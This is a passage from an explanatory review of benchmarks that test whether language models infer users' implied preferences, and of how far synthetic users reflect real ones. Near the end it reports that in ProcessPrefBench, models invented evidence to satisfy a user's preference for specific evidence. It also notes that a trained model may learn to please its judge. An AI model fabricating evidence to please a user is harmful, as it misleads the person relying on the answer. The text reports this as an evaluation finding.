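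These low scores left little room to measure the effect of implying a preference. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared PrefEval's three forms of expression with the reminder in place, using six other models from 2023 and 2024. Implied preferences were harder for the models overall. The Claude and Llama models had more trouble with the persona-driven form, and the Mistral models with the choice-based form, in which the user accepts or rejects options. Since the persona-driven user often states the preference outright in the middle of a longer discussion, some of the difficulty that Zhao and colleagues attribute to inference may come from having to find one sentence.

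Zhao and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics, using answers it had given when prompts included the reminder. On the remaining topics, the trained model followed stated preferences without a reminder better than the original model had with retrieval, the best of the other methods. Training on examples with ten exchanges of unrelated conversation also improved its performance when there were 70 such exchanges.

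### Why similarity search misses indirect cues

A common way to handle a long history is to search it for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, which is called *retrieval*. In RealPref's version, an embedding model turns each past exchange and the new request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then picks the five exchanges whose lists are most similar to the request's.

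Suppose the RealPref user who gave up sugary sodas asks what to drink on a long drive. She never stated the preference, but in a conversation about a beauty workshop she mentioned feeling sluggish all afternoon. The search will probably rank that remark below an old conversation about planning a road trip. It also scores each exchange separately, so it may not return a remark that is informative only when combined with others.

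A memory system can do some of the inference in advance. Mem0, for example, extracts notes from conversations, combines them across sessions and retrieves the notes instead of the conversations themselves. If it records that sodas make the user sluggish, that note will be much closer in meaning to a question about drinks than the workshop conversation was.

Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small experiment with a 142,000-token history. Qwen3-235B wrote the answers, and the judge scored each from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference.

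| Method | Direct statement | Stylistic expression | Experience feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4.452 | 3.885 | 3.702 |
| Mem0 | 4.476 | 4.222 | 4.292 |

Retrieval and Mem0 scored almost equally on direct statements. On experience feedback, retrieval's score fell by 0.75 points and Mem0's by only 0.18. This fits the idea that taking notes helps most when the evidence is indirect.

However, GPT-5 mini wrote the notes for Mem0, whereas retrieval used an embedding model that cannot draw conclusions, so some of Mem0's advantage may come from a stronger model reading the conversations first. The experiment also measured only awareness, which rewards answers for mentioning the preference, and this is easy when a note states it. A fairer comparison would have Qwen3-235B write the notes itself and would also report alignment scores.

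*Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation* (Li, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImplexConv, a dataset designed to make similarity search fail. It has 2,500 histories of about 100 sessions each, and tests two kinds of indirect evidence. *Opposed* evidence prevents the user from doing something they normally do. For example, a user who enjoys sports later mentions a broken leg, so an assistant that suggests a football match has overlooked the injury. *Supportive* evidence confirms something about the user. For example, a complaint that a newsletter section takes forever to draft suggests that the user shares facts on a personal blog.

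A language model wrote 20 opposed and 20 supportive scenarios for each fact about a user. Li, Bantupalli and colleagues discarded any that resembled the fact too closely, with people checking the borderline cases. They then added 15 sessions from other datasets that were more similar to the test question than the real evidence was. The opposed items also have five more distractions about the same subject.

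An *implicitness score* measures how indirect the evidence is. It equals 1 minus the similarity between the question and the correct answer. The score averages 64% for supportive items and 65% for opposed ones, compared with about 37% to 38% in two older collections of conversations.

This design shows why similarity search can fail, but not how often it fails with real users. If a search uses the same similarity measure and returns five sessions, at least 15 others will rank above the real evidence. Most of ImplexConv's evidence is also about circumstances and activities rather than preferences. For example, a broken leg keeps a user from playing sports this month but doesn't make them dislike sports.

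The proposed remedy, TaciTree, replaces the similarity search with a language model's judgment. It extracts facts from the history, groups related ones and summarizes each group, then groups and summarizes the summaries until only a few remain. When a question arrives, the model reads the top summaries, decides which could be relevant and looks only at the details beneath those. Li, Bantupalli and colleagues report 30% higher retrieval accuracy than other methods, using 40% to 60% fewer tokens. The method still depends on the summaries. If the broken leg is summarized only as "recent health matters", the model has to realize that health could affect weekend plans.

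Memory systems don't always help with implied information. *CUE-Mem* (September 2026) tested several on conversations where the implied evidence is in the background of pictures and recordings, which the researchers converted into written captions. With the full history, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered 72.4% of questions about explicit evidence but only 37.5% of those about implied evidence. The best memory system raised its score on implied evidence to 41.9%. Another, MemoryOS, scored 30.3%, little better than the 27.7% the model got without any history.

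People who read the captioned history in *CUE-Mem* answered 82.8% of the implicit questions correctly, so the captions evidently contained enough information to answer most of them. But the explicit and implicit questions are about different facts, so the difference in accuracy between them does not isolate the effect of leaving a fact unstated.

### PersonaMem-v2 and a small trained model

PersonaMem-v2, released in December 2025, has 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences, most of them implied. Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 5,000 questions, in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the open-ended answers.

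GPT-5-Chat got 46.2% of the open-ended questions right and 45.6% of the multiple-choice ones, where random guessing would get 25%. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which reason at greater length before answering, did best. The models were particularly bad at telling whose preference was being described. They were right 42.1% of the time when the preference was the user's own, but only 17.5% of the time when it was someone else's. They were also less accurate when a preference had changed (35.4%) than when it had stayed the same (40.1%), though results for changed preferences varied a lot.

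PersonaMem-v2 has no matching set in which users state the same preferences, so its scores can't be used to measure how much of the difficulty came from implication. The questions were hard for models of 2025, and Jiang and colleagues had made them harder by discarding those that GPT-5 could answer without the conversation.

Jiang and colleagues argue that reasoning is the bottleneck, because accuracy did not improve significantly when they shortened the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens. That seems to conflict with RealPref, where the GPT-5 models did much worse with longer histories. One possible explanation is that the sessions Jiang and colleagues removed were about programming and mathematics, which a model can easily recognize as irrelevant. The remaining 32,000 tokens still contained many other facts about the user. The researchers could have separated reasoning from search with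 a test like RealPref's Easy Test, in which a small model did very well when given only the relevant conversations.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 18,000 questions about other invented users. They first trained it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made it more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice, so a program could check the answers, and GPT-5-Chat judged the rest.

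In a second version, the model reads the 32,000-token history in pieces of up to 5,000 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a note of at most about 2,000 tokens. It doesn't see the question while taking notes, so it has to predict what will be useful. It then answers from the final note alone.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
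| Trained Qwen3-4B, notes only | 55.2% | 60.7% |

With 5,000 questions, differences of this size are not due to chance. A small model can clearly learn to do much better on this benchmark, and a short note can replace a history 16 times as long. It is less clear how far the trained model surpasses the best untrained one, because the paper's summary gives a range of 37% to 48% for the untrained models, while its results section gives 40% to 55% for versions of GPT-5.

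It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better inference about people. GPT-5 generated both the training and the test data, so Qwen3-4B may have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide preferences or write correct options. The same judge rewarded Qwen3-4B's open-ended answers in training and scored them in the test, so the model may also have learned what that judge scores highly. Training on thousands of similar questions might also have made it better at guessing the right option. Testing the trained model without the conversations would reveal such shortcuts, and testing it on RealPref would show whether its skill carries over to preferences hidden by a different process.

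Training on multiple-choice questions alone reduced open-ended performance by 13.1% compared with training on a mix of question types. A model can evidently become good at choosing a suitable answer without becoming equally good at writing one.

### Models from 2026

*HorizonBench* compares implied and stated preferences by changing only one sentence, and it reports results for two leading models of 2026. In this benchmark, a life event can change what a user wants, so a user who used to enjoy long explanations might want short ones after having a baby. The comparison used 200 items, each with one conversation that expressed the old preference and another about the event. In the implied version, the model had to infer the change from the event and any later conversations that reflected the new preference. In the stated version, the user also said, in one sentence at the end of the conversation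 about the event, that the preference had changed and what it was now.

When a change in preference was implied, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 76 of the 200 items. Stating the change corrected 33 of these answers but made 6 others wrong, a net improvement of 27 items, or 13.5 percentage points. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 4 Argon chose the old preference in 47 items when the change was implied, and stating it corrected 27 of them.

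This comparison is better than RPEval's at isolating the effect of stating the change, because everything else in the history stays the same. But the added sentence names both the preference and its new value, perhaps in the same terms as the answer options, whereas a real user might say only that they have less time to read these days. The improvement may therefore be larger than an ordinary statement would produce.

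GPT-6 Astra still got 43 of the 76 items wrong after the user had announced the change, and Gemini 4 Argon got 20 of its 47 wrong. Failure to infer an unstated change can't fully explain these errors. The models may have overlooked the sentence announcing the change, or given too much weight to the earlier conversation.

Unclear wording can make a preference harder for a model to follow, even when there is no dialogue to interpret. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on preference tasks rose from 65.6% to 98.9% when structured data replaced the original wording of the requirements, while Claude 5 Sonnet's rose only from 94.2% to 97.2%.

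## What synthetic conversations can and cannot show about real users

Suppose an assistant scores 80% on a test of implied preferences. A developer might expect it to satisfy about 80% of the real people who drop similar hints. That expectation rests on four premises:

- Invented users drop hints the way real users do.
- Real users have stable preferences that a sentence can capture.
- The answer that the researchers count as correct is the one a real user would want.
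- The assistant's side of the conversation, which the researchers' model also wrote, does not distort the result.

Showing that one assistant is better than another requires less evidence than showing how well either would do with real users, because a benchmark's scores could be too high for every assistant and still rank them correctly.

### Why researchers invent users

Researchers who invent a user decide what that user prefers before creating the conversation, so they can check whether an assistant infers the preference correctly. They can't check this with a stranger's chat history, because they can only guess what the stranger prefers.

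Invented users also let researchers change one thing at a time. Guo and colleagues could convey the same preference in four ways and place the same cues in histories of different lengths. A real person mentions a preference in whatever way occurs to them, so nobody can observe how the assistant would have responded if that person had been more direct.

Real users' conversation histories are also hard to share, because they contain details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels. RealPref and RPEval are public and don't reveal anyone's private information.

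Synthetic tests are most informative when an assistant fails. People could nearly always pick the right option in RealPref's Easy Test, so an assistant that can't do so from the same sessions lacks an ability it would also need with real users. A high score is weaker evidence that an assistant would succeed with real users, because they may be harder to interpret.

### How simulated users differ from people

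*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. The real conversations came from two public collections of chatbot logs and covered 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. A model summarized what each person was trying to do, and seven simulated users then attempted those tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

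Of the seven simulated users, three had only a generic instruction to act as a human, and three had a persona suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, was a model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages. In the table, a distance of 0 would mean that the simulated users disclosed the same kinds of personal information, or gave the same kinds of feedback, in the same proportions as real users.

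| User | Words per conversation | Distance in disclosure | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

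Giving a model a persona made its disclosures less realistic in all three cases, which is a concern for benchmarks such as RealPref that build each user from a detailed profile. The simulated users tended to mention their relationships, past activities and future plans more than real people did. The makeup artist's flash mob story describes a past activity, so an assistant in everyday use may hear far fewer stories of this kind than RealPref provides.

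Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback than real users. Praise for a suggestion is a cue to what the user prefers, but a real person who likes a suggestion may close the window without saying so. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

The study used only real conversations in which a person spent at least four turns on a single task, so they are not typical of all chatbot use. People may also reveal more to an assistant they have used for months. UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections. The simulated users had no preferences to hide, so the study shows that they disclose too much in general, but it does not show that they hint at preferences unrealistically.

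Other comparisons found similar differences in how simulated users and people write. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users working with AI agents asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. The question rate also varied among people, and Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of their turns. *SimulatorArena* (2025) likewise found simulated users too wordy and too polite. Politeness can hide a preference when a user thanks the assistant for a suggestion they dislike.

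These faults can be partly fixed. *SimulatorArena* had simulated users imitate a person's interaction style, such as how long their messages are and how they give feedback. In mathematics tutoring, this did more than anything else to bring the simulated users' ratings of assistants closer to human ratings.

Real users may be easier to help than invented ones in one respect, because they can correct the assistant. The instructions for RPEval and RealPref forbid the user to state the preference plainly, but a real person who gets a third gym recommendation can say, "I hate gyms." An assistant that missed every hint might still serve that person well from the fourth request on.

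### RealPref's evidence of realism

Guo and colleagues call RealPref a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" rather than a complete simulation of real users, but they offer two comparisons to support its quality.

Evaluators compared 100 preferences and conversations from RealPref, paired with 100 from PrefEval, and picked the one in each pair that seemed more consistent and plausible. The RealPref conversations used stylistic or experience cues, and the PrefEval ones were persona-driven. The evaluators had not seen RealPref before and did not know where each conversation came from. They chose RealPref in 69% of the comparisons and PrefEval in 13%, and the other 18% were ties.

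This is good evidence that RealPref's conversations read better than PrefEval's. Guo and colleagues concede that they had the advantage of newer language models. But models wrote both sets, so RealPref's conversations could still be quite unlike real ones.

Consistency is also a doubtful sign of realism. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had a language model score conversations between people, which averaged only 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. People often left their intentions unclear, answered too briefly, wandered off topic or repeated themselves. They were talking to each other, not to an assistant, but a real chat with an assistant that showed the same habits might well be rated less consistent than a synthetic one.

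In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated the quality of user behaviour in simulated dialogues and in a reference set from humans. The simulated users scored higher, at 0.851 against 0.772. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the simulated dialogues being longer and part to a wordy, cooperative style that the model favours. They warn against concluding that the simulated users are more human.

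Conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, average about 2.52 turns. About 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. RealPref's preference sessions have two to four turns, and its unrelated sessions have one or two. Guo and colleagues say that histories combining the two come closer to WildChat's pattern of many short conversations and a few long ones.

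A synthetic conversation can have a realistic number of turns but unrealistic hints. If anything, the figures are a reason to doubt that the hints are realistic, since 59% of WildChat conversations have a single turn, which gives the user no chance to convey a preference by reacting to the assistant's answer.

A more direct test would mix RealPref's conversations with real ones and ask readers to tell them apart. Readers might recognize the invented ones by their spelling or length, so the researchers should also compare the cues to users' preferences, for instance by counting how many a reader finds per thousand words.

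### Whether a sentence can capture a preference

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good evidence about how stable people's preferences are. In an earlier study, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote two to five sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. When 530 of them returned in 2025 and saw their statements again, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, although most now used AI much more often.

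That supports the idea that people have lasting preferences they can put into words. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because agreeing with your own old statement is easier than writing the same thing again. Nearly half of the participants (46.8%) also edited their statement. The researchers call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about a sentence. The statements were also about AI, and preferences about AI may last longer than preferences about things like salsa nights.

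Each participant then talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. Another was a Llama model whose instructions described the participant, with either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their stated preferences and earlier conversations. The other two were trained on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and the other to adapt to each person.

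After a single reply from each model, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the one with a written description 17.7%. The model with the description was chosen less often than the standard model, but it also wrote the shortest replies, and people favoured longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the description no longer made a significant difference to people's choices.

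The gap between the two trained models was small, which means that most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like and little came from adapting to the individual. RealPref, by contrast, is designed so that the individual's preference decides nearly every question. An assistant's score on it may therefore be a weak predictor of how much more its real users would enjoy its answers.

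People's behaviour was a poor guide to which model they said they preferred. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The model that ranked first on these measures was the person's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. Someone may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding them. A remark about treadmills gives more information about a preference than a word count does, but benchmarks rarely include behaviour that suggests the wrong preference.

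### What a profile leaves out

In a synthetic benchmark, the target preference is correct by definition, because the user was invented to have it. It is harder to know whether a real person with the same profile would want the answer that the researchers reward.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, statement about AI and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

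GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read the real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, even though they gave both judgements in the same session.

A profile of this kind evidently leaves out most of what determines a person's choice. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, and the four models may have been hard to tell apart. Still, an invented user consists only of a profile and whatever the language model adds, so a benchmark made of such users can't include the preferences that real people's profiles leave out.

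The simulated users did much better on averages, reproducing the relative popularity of the four models across all participants almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, and one version reversed the top two. Still, the result supports a modest use of synthetic tests, which is to tell clearly better assistants from clearly worse ones.

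A real user might also not want the assistant to act on an inference at all. Even an answer that matches the target preference perfectly can make the user uneasy about how the assistant knew. On a 0-to-100 acceptability scale, the participants rated personalization at 74.2 when it was based on preferences they had deliberately given and at 52.5 when it was based on passive inference. They rated the use of chat history in between, recognizing that it was useful but feeling that it gave them less control.

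For RPEval's labels, Feng and colleagues relied mainly on four in-house researchers, each with more than three years' experience of dialogue assistants. The researchers' high agreement shows that experts can apply the same written standard, but this doesn't mean that users share it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists and suggest using data from real users in future.

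### One model in several roles

GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered RPEval's data, judged the answers and was itself under test. Other benchmarks separate these roles to different degrees.

| Benchmark | Writer of the conversations | Judge of free answers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPEval | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 and three others |
| RealPref | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Seven models, not including the writer or the judge |
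| PersonaMem-v2 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat | Six OpenAI models |

Feng and colleagues argue that their quality checks prevent circular reasoning because the checks follow general standards for when a preference should affect an answer. But GPT-4.1 applied those standards to its own work. If it is wrong about when people want a preference followed, it can write an item that contains the error and then give that item full marks. Human annotators could remove such items from the test set, but no one checked most of the roughly 7,000 other items.

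GPT-4.1 wrote and marked the test but did not do especially well on it. With the plainest prompt, 69% of its written answers about single preferences matched the intended label, compared with 67% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for DeepSeek-V3. As the judge, GPT-4.1 also rated its own errors as slightly more serious than Qwen's. So there is no sign that it strongly favoured its own answers.

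Using one language model to write all the dialogues could raise every model's score. Language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's output, so they may interpret another model's hints more easily than a person's. Comparing models on the same dialogues can't reveal this effect. Researchers would need to have several models and some people write dialogues for the same preferences, then compare models' scores on each writer's dialogues.

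The problem is more serious when a model also decides what the user wants. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to adapt a model to a user by measuring how the model's internal activity changes after the user's feedback. The paper tests this method on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, which include career details but not the kind of answers the person likes. One model played each user in conversation, and another judged, from the same profile, which answers the user would prefer.

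The best version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's average Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. But the simulated user and the judge both had to guess a person's taste in answers from a job history. If both assume that an accountant wants tables, the method can succeed by learning that assumption, even if the real accountant dislikes tables. Wang and colleagues compared each user's adaptation with those of other users. This shows that the adaptation learned something specific to the profile, but not that the real person would prefer the adapted answers.

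### The scripted assistant

In a fixed transcript, the assistant under test did not write the earlier replies. Guo and colleagues instruct RealPref's scripted assistant to be warm and constructive and to offer more than one idea where possible, so its users have little to correct. Real assistants make worse mistakes, and people reveal a lot about their preferences when they correct those mistakes.

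The scripted replies may also influence the answer through their wording. Feng and colleagues examined a case in which the assistant has information that the user likes a lively home and often organizes small reunions. The user asks what to give a moody cat for Valentine's Day. Including the preference raises the probability of words such as "lively" and "reunion" sharply from almost zero, and the suggestions shift towards a party.

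Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a single case and a written preference, not with an assistant's past replies. If past replies have the same effect, a scripted assistant that keeps recommending "dance events" makes the next answer more likely to do so, whether or not the model has understood the user. A scripted assistant that misses the user's hints could lead the model to continue that pattern and ignore them too.

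Researchers could measure both effects by having another model rewrite the assistant's replies while keeping the user's messages the same. They would have to leave unchanged any reply that the user answers directly. If the scores changed much, the test results would depend on the assistant's scripted replies as well as on the user's cues.

### RPEval's test on a commercial assistant

Feng and colleagues tested their RP-Reasoner method on failures from a large commercial assistant as well as on invented users, and report that it resolved about 80% of those failures. In the table, "each preference" is the share of preferences that the answers used as intended, and "whole answer" is the share of answers that used every preference as intended.

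| Method | RPEval, each preference | RPEval, whole answer | Commercial failures, each preference | Commercial failures, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40.0% | 1.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Reminder to judge relevance | 39.5% | 1.3% | 24.1% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.5% | 6.7% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| RP-Reasoner | 52.2% | 24.0% | 83.4% | 73.4% |

The failures are useful evidence that real assistants misuse preferences. RP-Reasoner also came first on both sets, which is encouraging. But the plain prompt got 48.2% of the whole answers right, although every case was supposed to be a failure. When researchers select cases because a system got them wrong, a different model or even a second attempt will often get some of them right. RP-Reasoner's own contribution is therefore closer to its 25-point lead over the plain prompt.

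Feng and colleagues describe the patterns in the two sets as highly consistent and conclude that this validates RPEval. The results for the other three methods don't fit that description well. All three handled almost the same share of preferences correctly on RPEval, but on the commercial cases the plain prompt did more than twice as well as the reminder. A developer who used RPEval to choose between those two would have missed a large difference in practice.

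A test set made up only of failures can't show how often the assistant fails, or whether a new method spoils answers that used to be good. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. A new method corrects 40 of the 50 but spoils 95 of the other 950. It fixes 80% of the original failures, but the total number of failures rises from 50 to 105. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues would need a random sample of ordinary requests. They also don't report how many commercial cases they used, so it is hard to say how precise their percentages are.

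### Corrections from two real people

For *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) collected three months of conversations from two real users of an app for reading, annotating and discussing web pages with AI. The preferences studied concern how to do a piece of work, such as what counts as evidence or how deep an explanation should go.

In one case from April, a user corrected a product analysis that focused on market share, asking who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating that request. The case tests whether the assistant starts with the people who use the new product.

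The users judged their own conversations, keeping a correction, instruction or self-description only if it supported a standard for future work. They left out factual corrections and requests that concerned only the task at hand. They then judged separately whether the standard should improve the answer to a later request. This produced 66 cases.

Three models answered each request with and without the earlier conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how far each answer followed the preference, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (the preference changed the reasoning, structure or conclusion). Scores rose by an average of 0.204 with the full conversation, and by 0.244 with the model's own summary of the preference and an instruction to apply it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

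Even when given the right conversation, the models averaged only about 0.84 out of 2, where a score of 1 means that the preference had a local or cosmetic effect on the answer. However, the judge was somewhat stricter than human annotators, and two of the three models, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, are well behind the current best.

The share of answers with fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8% without the earlier conversations to 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary. In the published examples, the user prefers specific evidence, and the model invents some to comply. A benchmark that scored only whether answers fit the preference could count such an answer as a success.

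Yang and Liu acknowledge the limits of their study. One of the two users is also an author, and one user supplied 52 of the 66 cases. Because Yang and Liu selected the relevant conversation for each request, the models never had to find it. The preference should apply in every case, so the study can't detect over-personalization. Many of the corrections are instructions for the task at hand, so the assistant mainly has to infer that the user would want the same thing again.

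With real logs, too, models are tested on past conversations they didn't take part in. The users in these logs were reacting to Claude Code and Codex, so the models under test had to learn from corrections of mistakes they might not have made.

### A million signals from social media

*PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark that Jiang, Yuan and colleagues released in August 2026, has far more data. It includes 200 users and more than a million social media events, an average of over 4,000 per user in 30 days. About 5% of the signals are explicit, such as a like or a comment, and the rest are implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it.

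The 95% figure is about social media, so it doesn't mean that people imply 95% of their preferences when they talk to an assistant. Nearly 64% of the events are posts that the user skipped, and Jiang and colleagues note that someone may skip a post because they are busy.

They therefore require a lot of evidence before they accept a preference. An explicit event that supports it counts for one point and an implicit one for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, so it takes about 100 implicit events to establish one. RealPref's users, by contrast, convey a preference in two or three short sessions. A story about a flash mob is much stronger evidence than a lingering glance at a dance video, but the gap between a few sessions and 100 events shows how tidy the evidence in an invented conversation is.

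The 200 "anonymized" users are also partly synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws new users from the pool, so when a user's preference seems to change over the month, the data might come from different people. GPT-5.5, which was also among the models tested, then invented each user's name, career, personality and writing voice, and wrote their conversations with a chatbot. Those conversations are as synthetic as RealPref's, though the interests behind them come from real behaviour.

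In its main recommendation task, PersonaMem-v3 avoids one weakness of earlier benchmarks, which is relying on a researcher's opinion of what a user would want. A model ranks 16 posts, and the correct answer is one that the user engaged with soon afterwards. This measure is still imperfect, since people also engage with posts that annoy them.

### Paying people to write the conversations

A compromise between synthetic conversations and private logs is to have real people write conversations for research. Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, describes a method called LAPS, in which a language model guides paid workers as they compose dialogues over several sessions. The resulting dataset has 1,406 conversations and 11,215 preferences. The workers know that they are writing for a study, and the guidance may lead them to state preferences that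 they would otherwise only have hinted at. But unlike private logs, the conversations can be published.

Researchers could use such writers to test whether benchmark results hold in real use. They could ask people to privately record some of their preferences, including how strong each one is and any exceptions, and then use an assistant for ordinary tasks for a few weeks. Later, each person would make new requests and choose between answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. If the assistants that did best on RealPref or RPEval were also preferred in most of these choices, that would be a much better reason to trust the benchmarks than any comparison between synthetic datasets.
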